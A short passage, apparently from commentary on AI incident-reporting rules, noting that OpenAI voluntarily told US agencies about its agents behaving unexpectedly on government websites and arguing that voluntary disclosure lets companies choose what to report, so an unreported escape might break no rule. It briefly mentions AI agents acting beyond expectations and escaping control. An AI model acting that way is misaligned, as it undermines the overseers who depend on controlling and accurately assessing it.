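OpenAI disclosed more than these rules required. Condon reports that the company told US agencies about separate incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, although they didn't appear to have exposed any non-public information. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers another voluntary disclosure. These reports are useful, but a company that reports by choice also decides what to include and when. A competitor in San Francisco or Shanghai that had the same escape and didn't report it would probably have broken none of the rules in the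 table.
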